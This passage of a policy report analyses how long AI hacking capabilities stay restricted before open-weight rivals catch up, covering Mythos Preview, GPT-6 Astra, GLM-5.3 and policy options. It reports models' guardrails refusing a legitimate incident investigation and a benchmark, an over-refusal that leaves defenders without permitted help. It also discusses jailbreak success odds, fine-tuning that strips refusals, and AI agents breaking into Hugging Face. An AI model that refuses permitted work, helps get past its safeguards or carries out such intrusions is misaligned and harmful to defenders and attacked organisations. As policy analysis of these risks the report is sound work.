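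Repairs came much more slowly, at least in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 23,019 possible flaws, rating 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 1,587 were real, of which 1,094 were high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14 per cent. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts reported flaws of every severity and finds that 97 of 1,596 were patched, or about 6 per cent.

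The security expert Bruce Schneier questioned these data in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objecting that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. The second objection is fair. The first is weaker, because software companies by convention keep a new flaw secret for up to 90 days while someone repairs it, and only half that time had passed. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch.

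More worryingly, some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not write fixes fast enough. A stronger model doesn't give volunteers more time to check patches. By contrast, customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These flaws may have been less serious, but Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code. The time defenders need, D, seems to depend at least as much on who maintains the software as on who has the best model.

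A patch protects only the people who install it. Anthropic's counts include patches but not installations, so they don't measure how many hospitals or water companies were safer by the summer.

### The first rivals to Mythos Preview

Two days after Anthropic's announcement, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finishing a cyber product for a small set of partners. OpenAI also released GPT-5.5, a general model, before the end of April. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4 per cent of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview. A closed rival had therefore roughly matched Mythos Preview on these tasks within 23 days.

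In later tests by AISI, however, an updated Mythos Preview finished the 32-step network attack twice as often as GPT-5.5 and was the first model to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower". The table compares Mythos Preview with its first closed rival and two later open-weight models. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
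| Expert-level hacking tasks (AISI) | 68.6% | 71.4% | – | – |
| Complete runs of the 32-step attack | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | – |
| ExploitBench, with credit for partial progress | 57.2% | 40.7% | 32.2% | 54.4% (Z.ai's figure) |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits only (Anthropic) | 56 of 410 | – | – | 50 of 410 |

Schneier denies that Mythos Preview was ever better than other models at finding flaws. AISI's results count against this for the hardest work, since GPT-5.4 passed only 52.4 per cent of the expert tasks. But GPT-5.5's performance supports the narrower claim that Anthropic had no lasting monopoly on the skill.

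A rival's closed model can end a developer's exclusivity without ending the threshold window. If OpenAI had offered GPT-5.5 only to vetted defenders, the restricted group would have had two suppliers. OpenAI instead sold it to the general public with safeguards, so outsiders' access to its hacking skills depended on how well those safeguards worked. A month later, Anthropic still maintained that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos. OpenAI either disagreed or did not consider GPT-5.5 that kind of model, and Anthropic had no say in the decision.

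The next candidate to match Mythos Preview with open weights was Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out in July with its weights due by the 27th. TechInformed reports that it completed the network attack in one of ten attempts. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two government institutes still placed it significantly below the newest closed models. According to The Decoder, K3 gained full control of the target in none of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20. K3 therefore did not end the period in which no open-weight model matched Mythos Preview.

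GLM-5.3 came much closer, scoring only slightly below Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Z.ai delayed the release of the weights by two weeks, to 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic's announcement. That is the best estimate of how long the threshold window lasted for building exploits. It may have lasted longer for whole network attacks, on which GLM-5.3 has a weaker record.

For some defenders, 143 days was too short. Under the 90-day convention, a maintainer who learnt of a flaw after 30 May had a deadline that fell after the weights came out. The power, water and healthcare companies that joined on 2 June had 87 days, minus the time they needed to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Those that could repair their own code quickly may have finished in time, but others had to wait for suppliers.

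On 2 June, Anthropic said it expected many other AI companies to have such models within six to 12 months. That forecast may still be right, but a single company, Z.ai, ended the period of restricted access in less than three months.

### Astra: a public model with withheld skills

Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public entirely, whereas OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but withheld some of its capabilities.

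In August OpenAI warned that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its safety rules. It strengthened protection of the model's weights and moved testing into isolated environments. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first time it had given any model that rating. A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

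OpenAI designed its safeguards to stop ordinary users from getting this kind of help. Defenders also lost access to much of it at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the most advanced functions went to a small group of testers, which Fortune (2026) describes as a handful of partners. OpenAI planned to extend this access through Daybreak Blue, part of its programme for defenders. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the general rollout began two days later.

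The withheld skills were considerable. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, on attacks against real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63 per cent on easy challenges, compared with 14 per cent for Sol, and 39 per cent on hard ones, compared with 17 per cent. Neither model solved any in the most difficult class. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench. Because Astra might have seen the vulnerabilities in that benchmark during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recent vulnerabilities. Astra discovered two previously unknown vulnerabilities while taking it.

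Outsiders needed someone else's account to use Mythos Preview, but they can buy their own for Astra and try to get past its safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks seeking hacking help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's refusal rate, an attacker making ten independent attempts would have a 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59 per cent, chance of at least one success. The true chance is probably lower, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI adds classifiers and monitoring. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more requests from users flagged as risky. Still, one useful answer may be enough for an attacker who needs a single exploit, and the developer can't take it back.

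### How much of a lead Astra gave

On 1 December, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), about its hardest range so far. Zero Energy simulates a research company with separate networks for office work, administration and research. Unlike the older 32-step range, it has strong security controls and no deliberately planted attack route. The agents started without a password and had to obtain the scrambled form of the research network's administrator password. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

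GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for each success, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) also lists reasons for caution. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security staff responded to the attack, and one important Windows protection was off. A mistake in the router's settings also let the agents reach internal systems more easily than the designers intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but did not think it proved that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

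By early December, no closed rival had been shown to match Astra on this kind of attack. But AISI had not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy, so a rival may well have had the ability already. Anthropic in particular was offering newer Mythos models to vetted customers. The Mythos Preview case suggests that such a lead over closed rivals can be very short. Three months without a comparable test is weak evidence that Astra's lead lasted longer.

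No open-weight model had been shown to match Astra either. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, where OpenAI reported 100 for Astra. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, the lag Barry measured for GLM-5.3, one as good as Astra would appear in March or April 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and a jump as large as Astra's may take longer to copy.

A threshold window is hard to use if nobody can tell when it opened. AISI's result came 89 days after the rollout of GPT-6.2 Astra, so defenders who waited for it before taking the model seriously lost that time. *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report from TRT Haber, says AISI had planned to use the range for several months, but a model beat it as soon as AISI tried. By then, Astra had been on general sale for two weeks, with stricter safeguards on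 dangerous cyber help and a security review for users who wanted more.

Together, the two American restrictions look more like a continuing lead for vetted defenders than a single long period of advance access. GLM-5.3's weights were due on 28 August, and OpenAI began rolling out Astra six days later, so defenders lost their advantage at one level of capability and soon gained one at another. This helps a company that can scan and repair its software with each new model, but does little for one that needs more than five months to make repairs.

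### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai also restricted a model, though much more briefly. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it wrote that the weights would be "publicly available soon in two weeks", as quoted by SemiAnalysis. Z.ai withheld only the weights, and customers could already use the model through its interface and coding products. Axios adds that selected security partners could work with the model in controlled environments.

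Z.ai then released the weights under a licence that allows almost any use. It acknowledged that it would have no control over how people changed or used them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the lasting registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models.

Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing the weights was about as long as a maintainer took to patch one serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. The delay gave Z.ai time for safety checks and its partners time to fix a few urgent problems, but it left users almost no time to install the repairs. Compared with a lag of several months, it hardly changes the length of a threshold window. But it shows that a developer of open-weight models will sometimes hold back weights for safety reasons, which might matter more if the practice became common and the delays grew longer.

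Z.ai's claim to lead the world at finding flaws rests on CyberGym, a test with 1,507 tasks. Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3, the description that accompanies the weights, gives these scores:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in six hours | 130 of 869 | 247 of 869 | 293 of 869 |

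This comparison is with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic sells to the public. The card has no result for Mythos 5, the restricted model, so it doesn't show that GLM-5.3 beat Mythos 5. It also labels Fable 5's results "with fallback", which probably means that a weaker model took over when safeguards blocked a request. If so, the results understate what Fable 5 can do without the safeguards.

GLM-5.3 leads Fable 5 by 0.7 points, or about 11 of the 1,507 tasks, and Z.ai ran it on the test only once. Chance alone produces a standard error of roughly 0.9 points in GLM-5.3's score, so the two models are tied. On the tests that require a working attack, GLM-5.3 is far behind, according to Z.ai's own figures. That agrees with the independent estimates of a lag of several months. Z.ai deserves some credit for publishing the unflattering results alongside the flattering one.

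Equal performance at finding flaws still matters, and copies of the model are spreading. Its Hugging Face page recorded 410,074 downloads in one month and listed 37 versions that other people had compressed to run on smaller machines.

### Hugging Face's defence

These controls hinder defenders outside the restricted group. In July, Hugging Face tried to use leading American models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents. Axios reports that the models' guardrails blocked the requests. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead.

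The refusals are not surprising, because an investigator has to ask about the same exploits and stolen passwords as an attacker. The Next Web reports that SaferAI could not finish its hacking benchmark with Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so often. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, which made it useful to Hugging Face but also makes it equally useful to a criminal.

The case is good evidence that an open-weight model can help defenders when closed developers' rules have failed them. GLM-5.2 was some months behind the closed frontier, so a defender doesn't always need a model as strong as the attacker's. Examining the traces of a break-in is a more bounded task than carrying one out. But one investigation can't show that open release helps defenders more than attackers overall.

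Developers of closed models can reduce this problem by vetting defenders in advance. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many defenders had been facing high refusal rates, and on 10 August OpenAI offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that refuses less. That was four weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. A company can't wait that long during a break-in, so it has to be vetted already.

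By June, Project Glasswing had about 200 members, but Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced cyber tools. Even if only 200,000 need it, the programme had reached about one in a thousand of them.

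## Policy analysis: what could lengthen the window

Anthropic and OpenAI could bind only themselves when they restricted Mythos Preview and Astra. Governments can also bind a company's rivals by controlling chips, setting rules for open releases or making agreements with other countries. In the formula W = (t_A − t_S) + L + d, such measures could widen the interval between services and agents (t_A − t_S), lengthen the lag (L) or give outsiders more work after a download (d). Better security for weights would instead lower the leak rate λ, and better preparation would reduce D, the time defenders need.

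### The law in December 2026

The US government does not ban open-weight models, and on 24 November a White House official described its policy as "strong support" for them (Reuters, *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington*, 2026). The support has limits, since the White House's list of 15 critical technologies leaves out open-weight AI (Stan, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, 2026).

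Washington has used milder measures against Chinese models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) mentions bans on government purchases and notes that, by mid-October, no Chinese open-weight developer had been put on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, for distillation. In November, officials were considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

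An executive order from June allows the government to examine certain models up to 30 days before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that developers submit models voluntarily and that the tests cover only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026) reports that the White House has no plans to publish the details. The review therefore leaves out American open-weight models, which developers cannot recall after release. Officials may think these models are still too weak to matter, and Xinhua reports that a breakthrough could bring them under review later.

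The EU's AI Act does not ban open release either. It spares free and open-source general models some documentation duties, unless they pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The largest Chinese training runs took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), so a few Chinese models probably exceed the EU's threshold.

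China proposed stricter export rules on 16 October. The draft, described in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), would require a licence to export the weights of any model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten for certain abilities. It would also ban exports of some AI tools that write malicious code for attacks on critical systems. The law firm JT&N stressed in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that the licences and bans were still proposals in November, but exporters already had to register exports of the listed technologies.

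China's draft export controls on AI technology treat open release leniently, so they need not end large Chinese open-weight models. The draft exempts technology that is already public. The Commerce Ministry also promises automatic licences for open-sourcing restricted AI technology, in an explanation reprinted in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Within a week of the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases, according to a state media account cited in ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

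A Chinese developer might therefore find it harder to get a licence to install a large model on one foreign customer's servers than to publish it for everyone. For a threshold window, publishing should be the harder of the two to license. The ban on malicious-code tools is more useful, because the automatic licences apply only to restricted technologies, not prohibited ones.

### Delaying open releases

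The most direct way to lengthen L is to make developers wait before they publish weights. If every open-weight developer waited three months longer, outsiders would get each new level of capability three months later, provided nobody stole the models and no developer sold unrestricted access in the meantime. The delay would be temporary and wouldn't require anyone to monitor private computers. Z.ai has already tried a two-week delay.

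A government that announces a delay in advance may at first shorten the lag. ChinaTalk notes that the Chinese draft rules give developers a reason to rush out large models before the rules become final. A delay may also not apply to the developer of the strongest open-weight model. In early December 2026 that model was Chinese, so an American delay alone would not have lengthened the lag.

The leading American companies want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes granting it if they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after passing an independent risk evaluation. The evaluation could catch a dangerous model before its release, which cannot be undone, and cooperation might lower λ and make distillation harder.

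But the proposal also requires the American models to be good enough to beat Chinese ones. Such a model would be at least as capable as the best model outsiders can already download, so releasing it would either leave the lag unchanged or shorten it. The proposal therefore cannot lengthen the window unless Chinese developers slow down too, though it may be good competition policy and would give the public safer models than some they now use.

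They may be doing so already. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that Alibaba released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without the weights. The draft rules may have contributed to that decision, though Alibaba had kept its strongest models closed before.

### Controlling chips

Export controls are also meant to increase L, by widening the leaders' advantage in compute. In the earlier distillation example, tripling that advantage raised the lag from 6.3 months to 12. On paper, no other measure that a single government can impose would increase the lag nearly as much.

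On 16 November the US Commerce Department tried to stop Chinese companies from renting chips in other countries that they are not allowed to buy. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to export chips to any data centre that will give companies from China and certain other countries more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide.

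An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If training uses 40 per cent of that capacity, 750 H100s would take about two years to complete 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the size of the largest Chinese training runs. A developer restricted to a data centre of that size could not keep up with the frontier, but it could still fine-tune an existing model and run many agents.

Chip export controls are hard to enforce. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes suspicions that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China. Even perfect enforcement would not be enough, because export controls work only at the right chokepoints, as Khawam argued in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Chip controls can stop a company from training a future model like Kimi K3, but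 they do little to stop people from running one that has already been released.

### How a compute cap erodes

A compute cap is a legal limit on the amount of computation that anyone may use to train a model. Suppose that a dangerous capability takes compute C₀ today, and that better methods reduce the requirement by a factor g each year. After t years the capability takes only C₀ / gᵗ. An actor limited to a tenth of C₀ therefore reaches it when gᵗ = 10, or after

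t = ln 10 / ln g years

| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Wait with a tenth of the compute | Wait with a hundredth | Extra wait from halving the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 months | 50 months | 7.6 months |
| 6 | 15 months | 31 months | 4.6 months |
| 16 | 10 months | 20 months | 3.0 months |
| 60 | 7 months | 13 months | 2.0 months |

The first rate is close to Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months, which corresponds to a g of 2.8. The other three rates are illustrative, but cases described earlier suggest that high rates are possible for short periods. DeepSeek's R1 used roughly a tenth of o1's compute and caught up with o1-preview after 4.3 to 8.5 months. This would imply a yearly rate of 26 or more, though the estimate of o1's compute is speculative. RoseTTAFold used about half of AlphaFold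 2's compute seven months later, which would be a yearly rate of 3.3 if the two were equally accurate, but RoseTTAFold was less accurate.

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's figure averages many years of research and concerns how well models predict text. R1 caught up on reasoning, a new method that its inventors had had little time to make efficient. DeepSeek also knew what it was trying to copy and may have learnt from OpenAI's outputs. A follower's saving can therefore be much larger than the field's usual yearly progress, especially just after a breakthrough. Training towards a benchmark can make the saving look larger still. I would plan a cap around the faster rates, because a threshold window closes as soon as one follower catches up.

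To keep a fixed capability out of reach, a regulator would have to divide the cap by g every year. At g = 3, a cap of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10²³ within five years, and the lower cap would apply to far more organisations. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner makes a similar point in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, where she imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear bomb kept shrinking until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under scrutiny.

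A compute cap might also slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it, because researchers need compute to test better methods. If a strict cap on all AI computation reduced g from 6 to 3, a developer with a tenth of the compute would have to wait 25 months instead of 15. The size of this effect is hard to know, since researchers can also test many ideas on small models.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of rising efficiency. The *access effect* is that more actors can afford a given level of performance. The *performance effect* is that each actor gets better performance from the compute it already has. In their example, a large investor reaches a capability before an actor with a moderate budget does, but efficiency also lets larger investors reach much higher performance.

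The access effect closes a threshold window, while the performance effect helps to preserve a standing lead. At g = 3, an actor with a tenth of the compute reaches the dangerous capability after 25 months. By then, the leader can do with C₀ what would once have taken 10C₀. A cap that applies to everyone can remove this advantage if it holds the leader down to the follower's budget, because the leader then has no extra compute to turn into better defences. A government therefore has to decide whether it wants to protect the window or the lead.

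### Removing dangerous skills

A developer can also try to make an open-weight model less useful to attackers. It can remove texts on a dangerous subject, such as how to make a virus more infectious, from the training data. Fine-tuning can quickly undo refusal training, but if the model was never trained on those texts, an attacker has to teach it the subject from scratch. The developer can also train the model to resist fine-tuning, by simulating an attacker's attempts and adjusting the weights until the model stays bad at the dangerous task afterwards.

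Both methods increase d. They look most promising in biology, where much of the dangerous knowledge is in a small specialist literature that ordinary users rarely need. But a user can put missing documents into the prompt or train the model on them. Reuters reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that sufficiently capable AI could use publicly available materials to help spread infectious diseases.

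Hacking is a worse candidate for filtering because it draws on general programming skill. To repair a flaw, a model usually has to understand it, and that understanding also helps an attacker. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Neither example shows how long the reduction would survive further training. Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 with only about two months of further training, and outsiders with enough compute could try the same with a weakened model.

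If that took them two months, W would grow by two months for the first group to succeed. That group might then publish the modified weights, and d would fall back to almost nothing for everyone else. Filtering is still worth doing where it costs little, because it would stop people who have neither the skill nor the patience to retrain a model. It gives much less protection against organised groups.

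### Keeping tools from becoming agents

All of these measures act on L or d, while Drexler's original plan depended on t_A − t_S, the interval between services and agents. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes to create something like that interval by law. He defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Society would not build systems that combine all three at or above the best human level, and would instead develop "Tool AI", which is close to Drexler's services. These tools can be very capable, and people can combine several of them into larger systems that remain under human oversight.

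Aguirre wants governments to require developers to account for the compute they use, and to put hard caps on compute for training and operation, enforced partly through security features built into the chips. Governments would also hold developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine the three properties, but protect makers of more limited tools from that liability. They would regulate systems more tightly as the risk rises.

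The best argument for this plan is that only a few companies make specialised AI chips, so governments could check compliance without watching every programmer. Liability would also give companies a strong reason to sell tools instead of agents, because they might have to pay for everything their agents did.

The caps are the weaker part of the plan. A training cap limits a model's capability whether the model is used as a tool or an agent. A cap on operation is better targeted, because agents use a lot of computation over long tasks. But Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox cost only about $1,000 each to run, and a limit low enough to prevent them would also stop a lot of ordinary work. Chips sold before the law took effect would also lack the new security features.

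Even under strict liability, a court can hold people liable only if it can find them. A developer could comply fully and publish a very intelligent, general tool, and an anonymous user could then add a scaffold that makes it autonomous. The services-only period would last only as long as the strongest tools stayed behind interfaces or could not be turned into agents. Aguirre's plan therefore depends on restricted access, and it also needs international agreement. It is still the only proposal here that could restore such a period at a higher level of capability, so it is worth taking seriously despite its poor prospects.

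### Using the lag to adapt

Toner would put most of the effort into preparing society for the spread of advanced AI rather than into delaying it. She agrees that attackers will misuse the technology and that society is unprepared, but doubts that governments can keep a given level of capability from spreading for more than a couple of years. She calls the time available to prepare, between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability, an *adaptation buffer*.

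Much of that preparation does not need a frontier model. Toner's examples include training the operators of critical infrastructure, planning for recovery after a major cyberattack, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. She also favours modest delays to open releases and better forecasts of dangerous capabilities. A forecast lets defenders start before t_S. If the lag is six months and defenders foresee a dangerous capability four months before any closed model has it, they have ten months to prepare, but only for work that does not require the new model.

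Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues made the underlying argument in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), which says that controlling who has advanced AI becomes harder as more developers build it, and that controls also get in the way of beneficial uses. They therefore urge governments to reduce the harm a capability causes at a given level of spread. In this report's terms, that means reducing D and the damage done by attacks that still succeed.

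*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, puts the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that modest measures, such as testing before release, could give defenders more time. But to stop capabilities from spreading altogether, a government would need to license models and restrict open weights, and perhaps access through interfaces as well. They expect such powers to grow with each new technology. They also think a policy that relies on one barrier is brittle, because a single cheaper training method could break it after years in which nobody had prepared.

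Kapoor and Narayanan cite fuzzers, which are programs that find flaws by feeding software unusual input. Fuzzers have outperformed people at some kinds of search for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited more than attackers, partly because they had better access to the systems under test. This precedent is encouraging but limited, because a fuzzer leaves most of the attack to a person and GLM-5.3 can build a working exploit by itself. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect a smooth transition, and they single out schools, hospitals and power grids as poorly defended.

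Slow repairs to open-source software during Project Glasswing show how difficult adaptation can be. Money for volunteer maintainers might reduce D more than a better model would. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at the slow work resilience requires, which involves cooperation among many agencies and new funding.

Adaptation also does little to address Drexler's main worry, since better patching and a stock of masks are unlikely to contain a hostile superintelligent agent. Toner limits her argument to misuse and is much less hopeful about AI systems that escape human control. She also says that very rapid progress could overwhelm the strategy.

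### The case for open weights

Every extra month of lag hurts outsiders, including many defenders, researchers and ordinary businesses. Hugging Face, for example, relied on GLM-5.2 after its break-in. Researchers can also examine and modify an open-weight model without its developer's permission.

American companies have strong economic reasons to use open-weight models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) discusses a November report from the US House of Representatives on American companies' use of Chinese models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, 60 per cent of American usage in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Actual use is probably higher, because OpenRouter's figures exclude companies that run models on their own servers. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API. Airbnb told the investigators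 that closed models offered limited flexibility, and Anysphere built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5.

Open weights also spread power. If only a few companies have the strongest models, they and the governments that oversee them decide who may use those models and on what terms. A longer threshold window prolongs that control. Aguirre fears such concentration as much as supporters of open weights do, although his remedy is to stop anyone from building AGI. I find this drawback of restricted access the hardest to weigh, because if the few with access used their lead badly, they could do more lasting damage than the attackers the restrictions were supposed to keep out.

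Both sides have commercial interests. In a letter, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, urged the US government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, which help Nvidia sell chips to more customers. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, declined to sign it. Yet both companies oppose a blanket ban, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). The practical dispute is over the few models that might be too dangerous to publish.

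The benefits of open release seem to justify it for most models. The case is weaker for a model that can build reliable attacks on its own, since criminals already use less capable ones. Ding and Anderson cite a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Delaying the release of the most dangerous models by a few months would preserve most of the benefits, because businesses could keep using earlier models while they waited.

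### When one country refuses

An agreement to delay releases can last only until one developer decides to release. China can completely defeat an American delay by continuing to publish. A Chinese delay without the US would still have given defenders about three extra months in early December.

Chip controls can still work if some countries refuse to cooperate. The US rule of November requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries with a high risk of diversion, and Washington can threaten import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. Such threats would achieve little against a country that makes enough advanced chips itself. An international cap on compute is more fragile, because a country that already has the chips can ignore it, and publishing a single resulting model would make it available to everyone else.

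Repairing vulnerable systems reduces risk whether or not foreign governments restrict open weights. A water company that fixes its control system, for example, is safer whatever China or the US decides, although it may still depend on a foreign supplier for the patch.

A shared delay for models with the strongest hacking abilities looks like the most plausible agreement. China's draft already bans the export of some of these abilities, and the US review applies only to closed models that have them. China's Commerce Ministry also says it wants to work with other countries on the spread of AI technology and loss of control. But the US would have to add open-weight models to its review, and China would have to refuse some releases that now qualify for an automatic licence.
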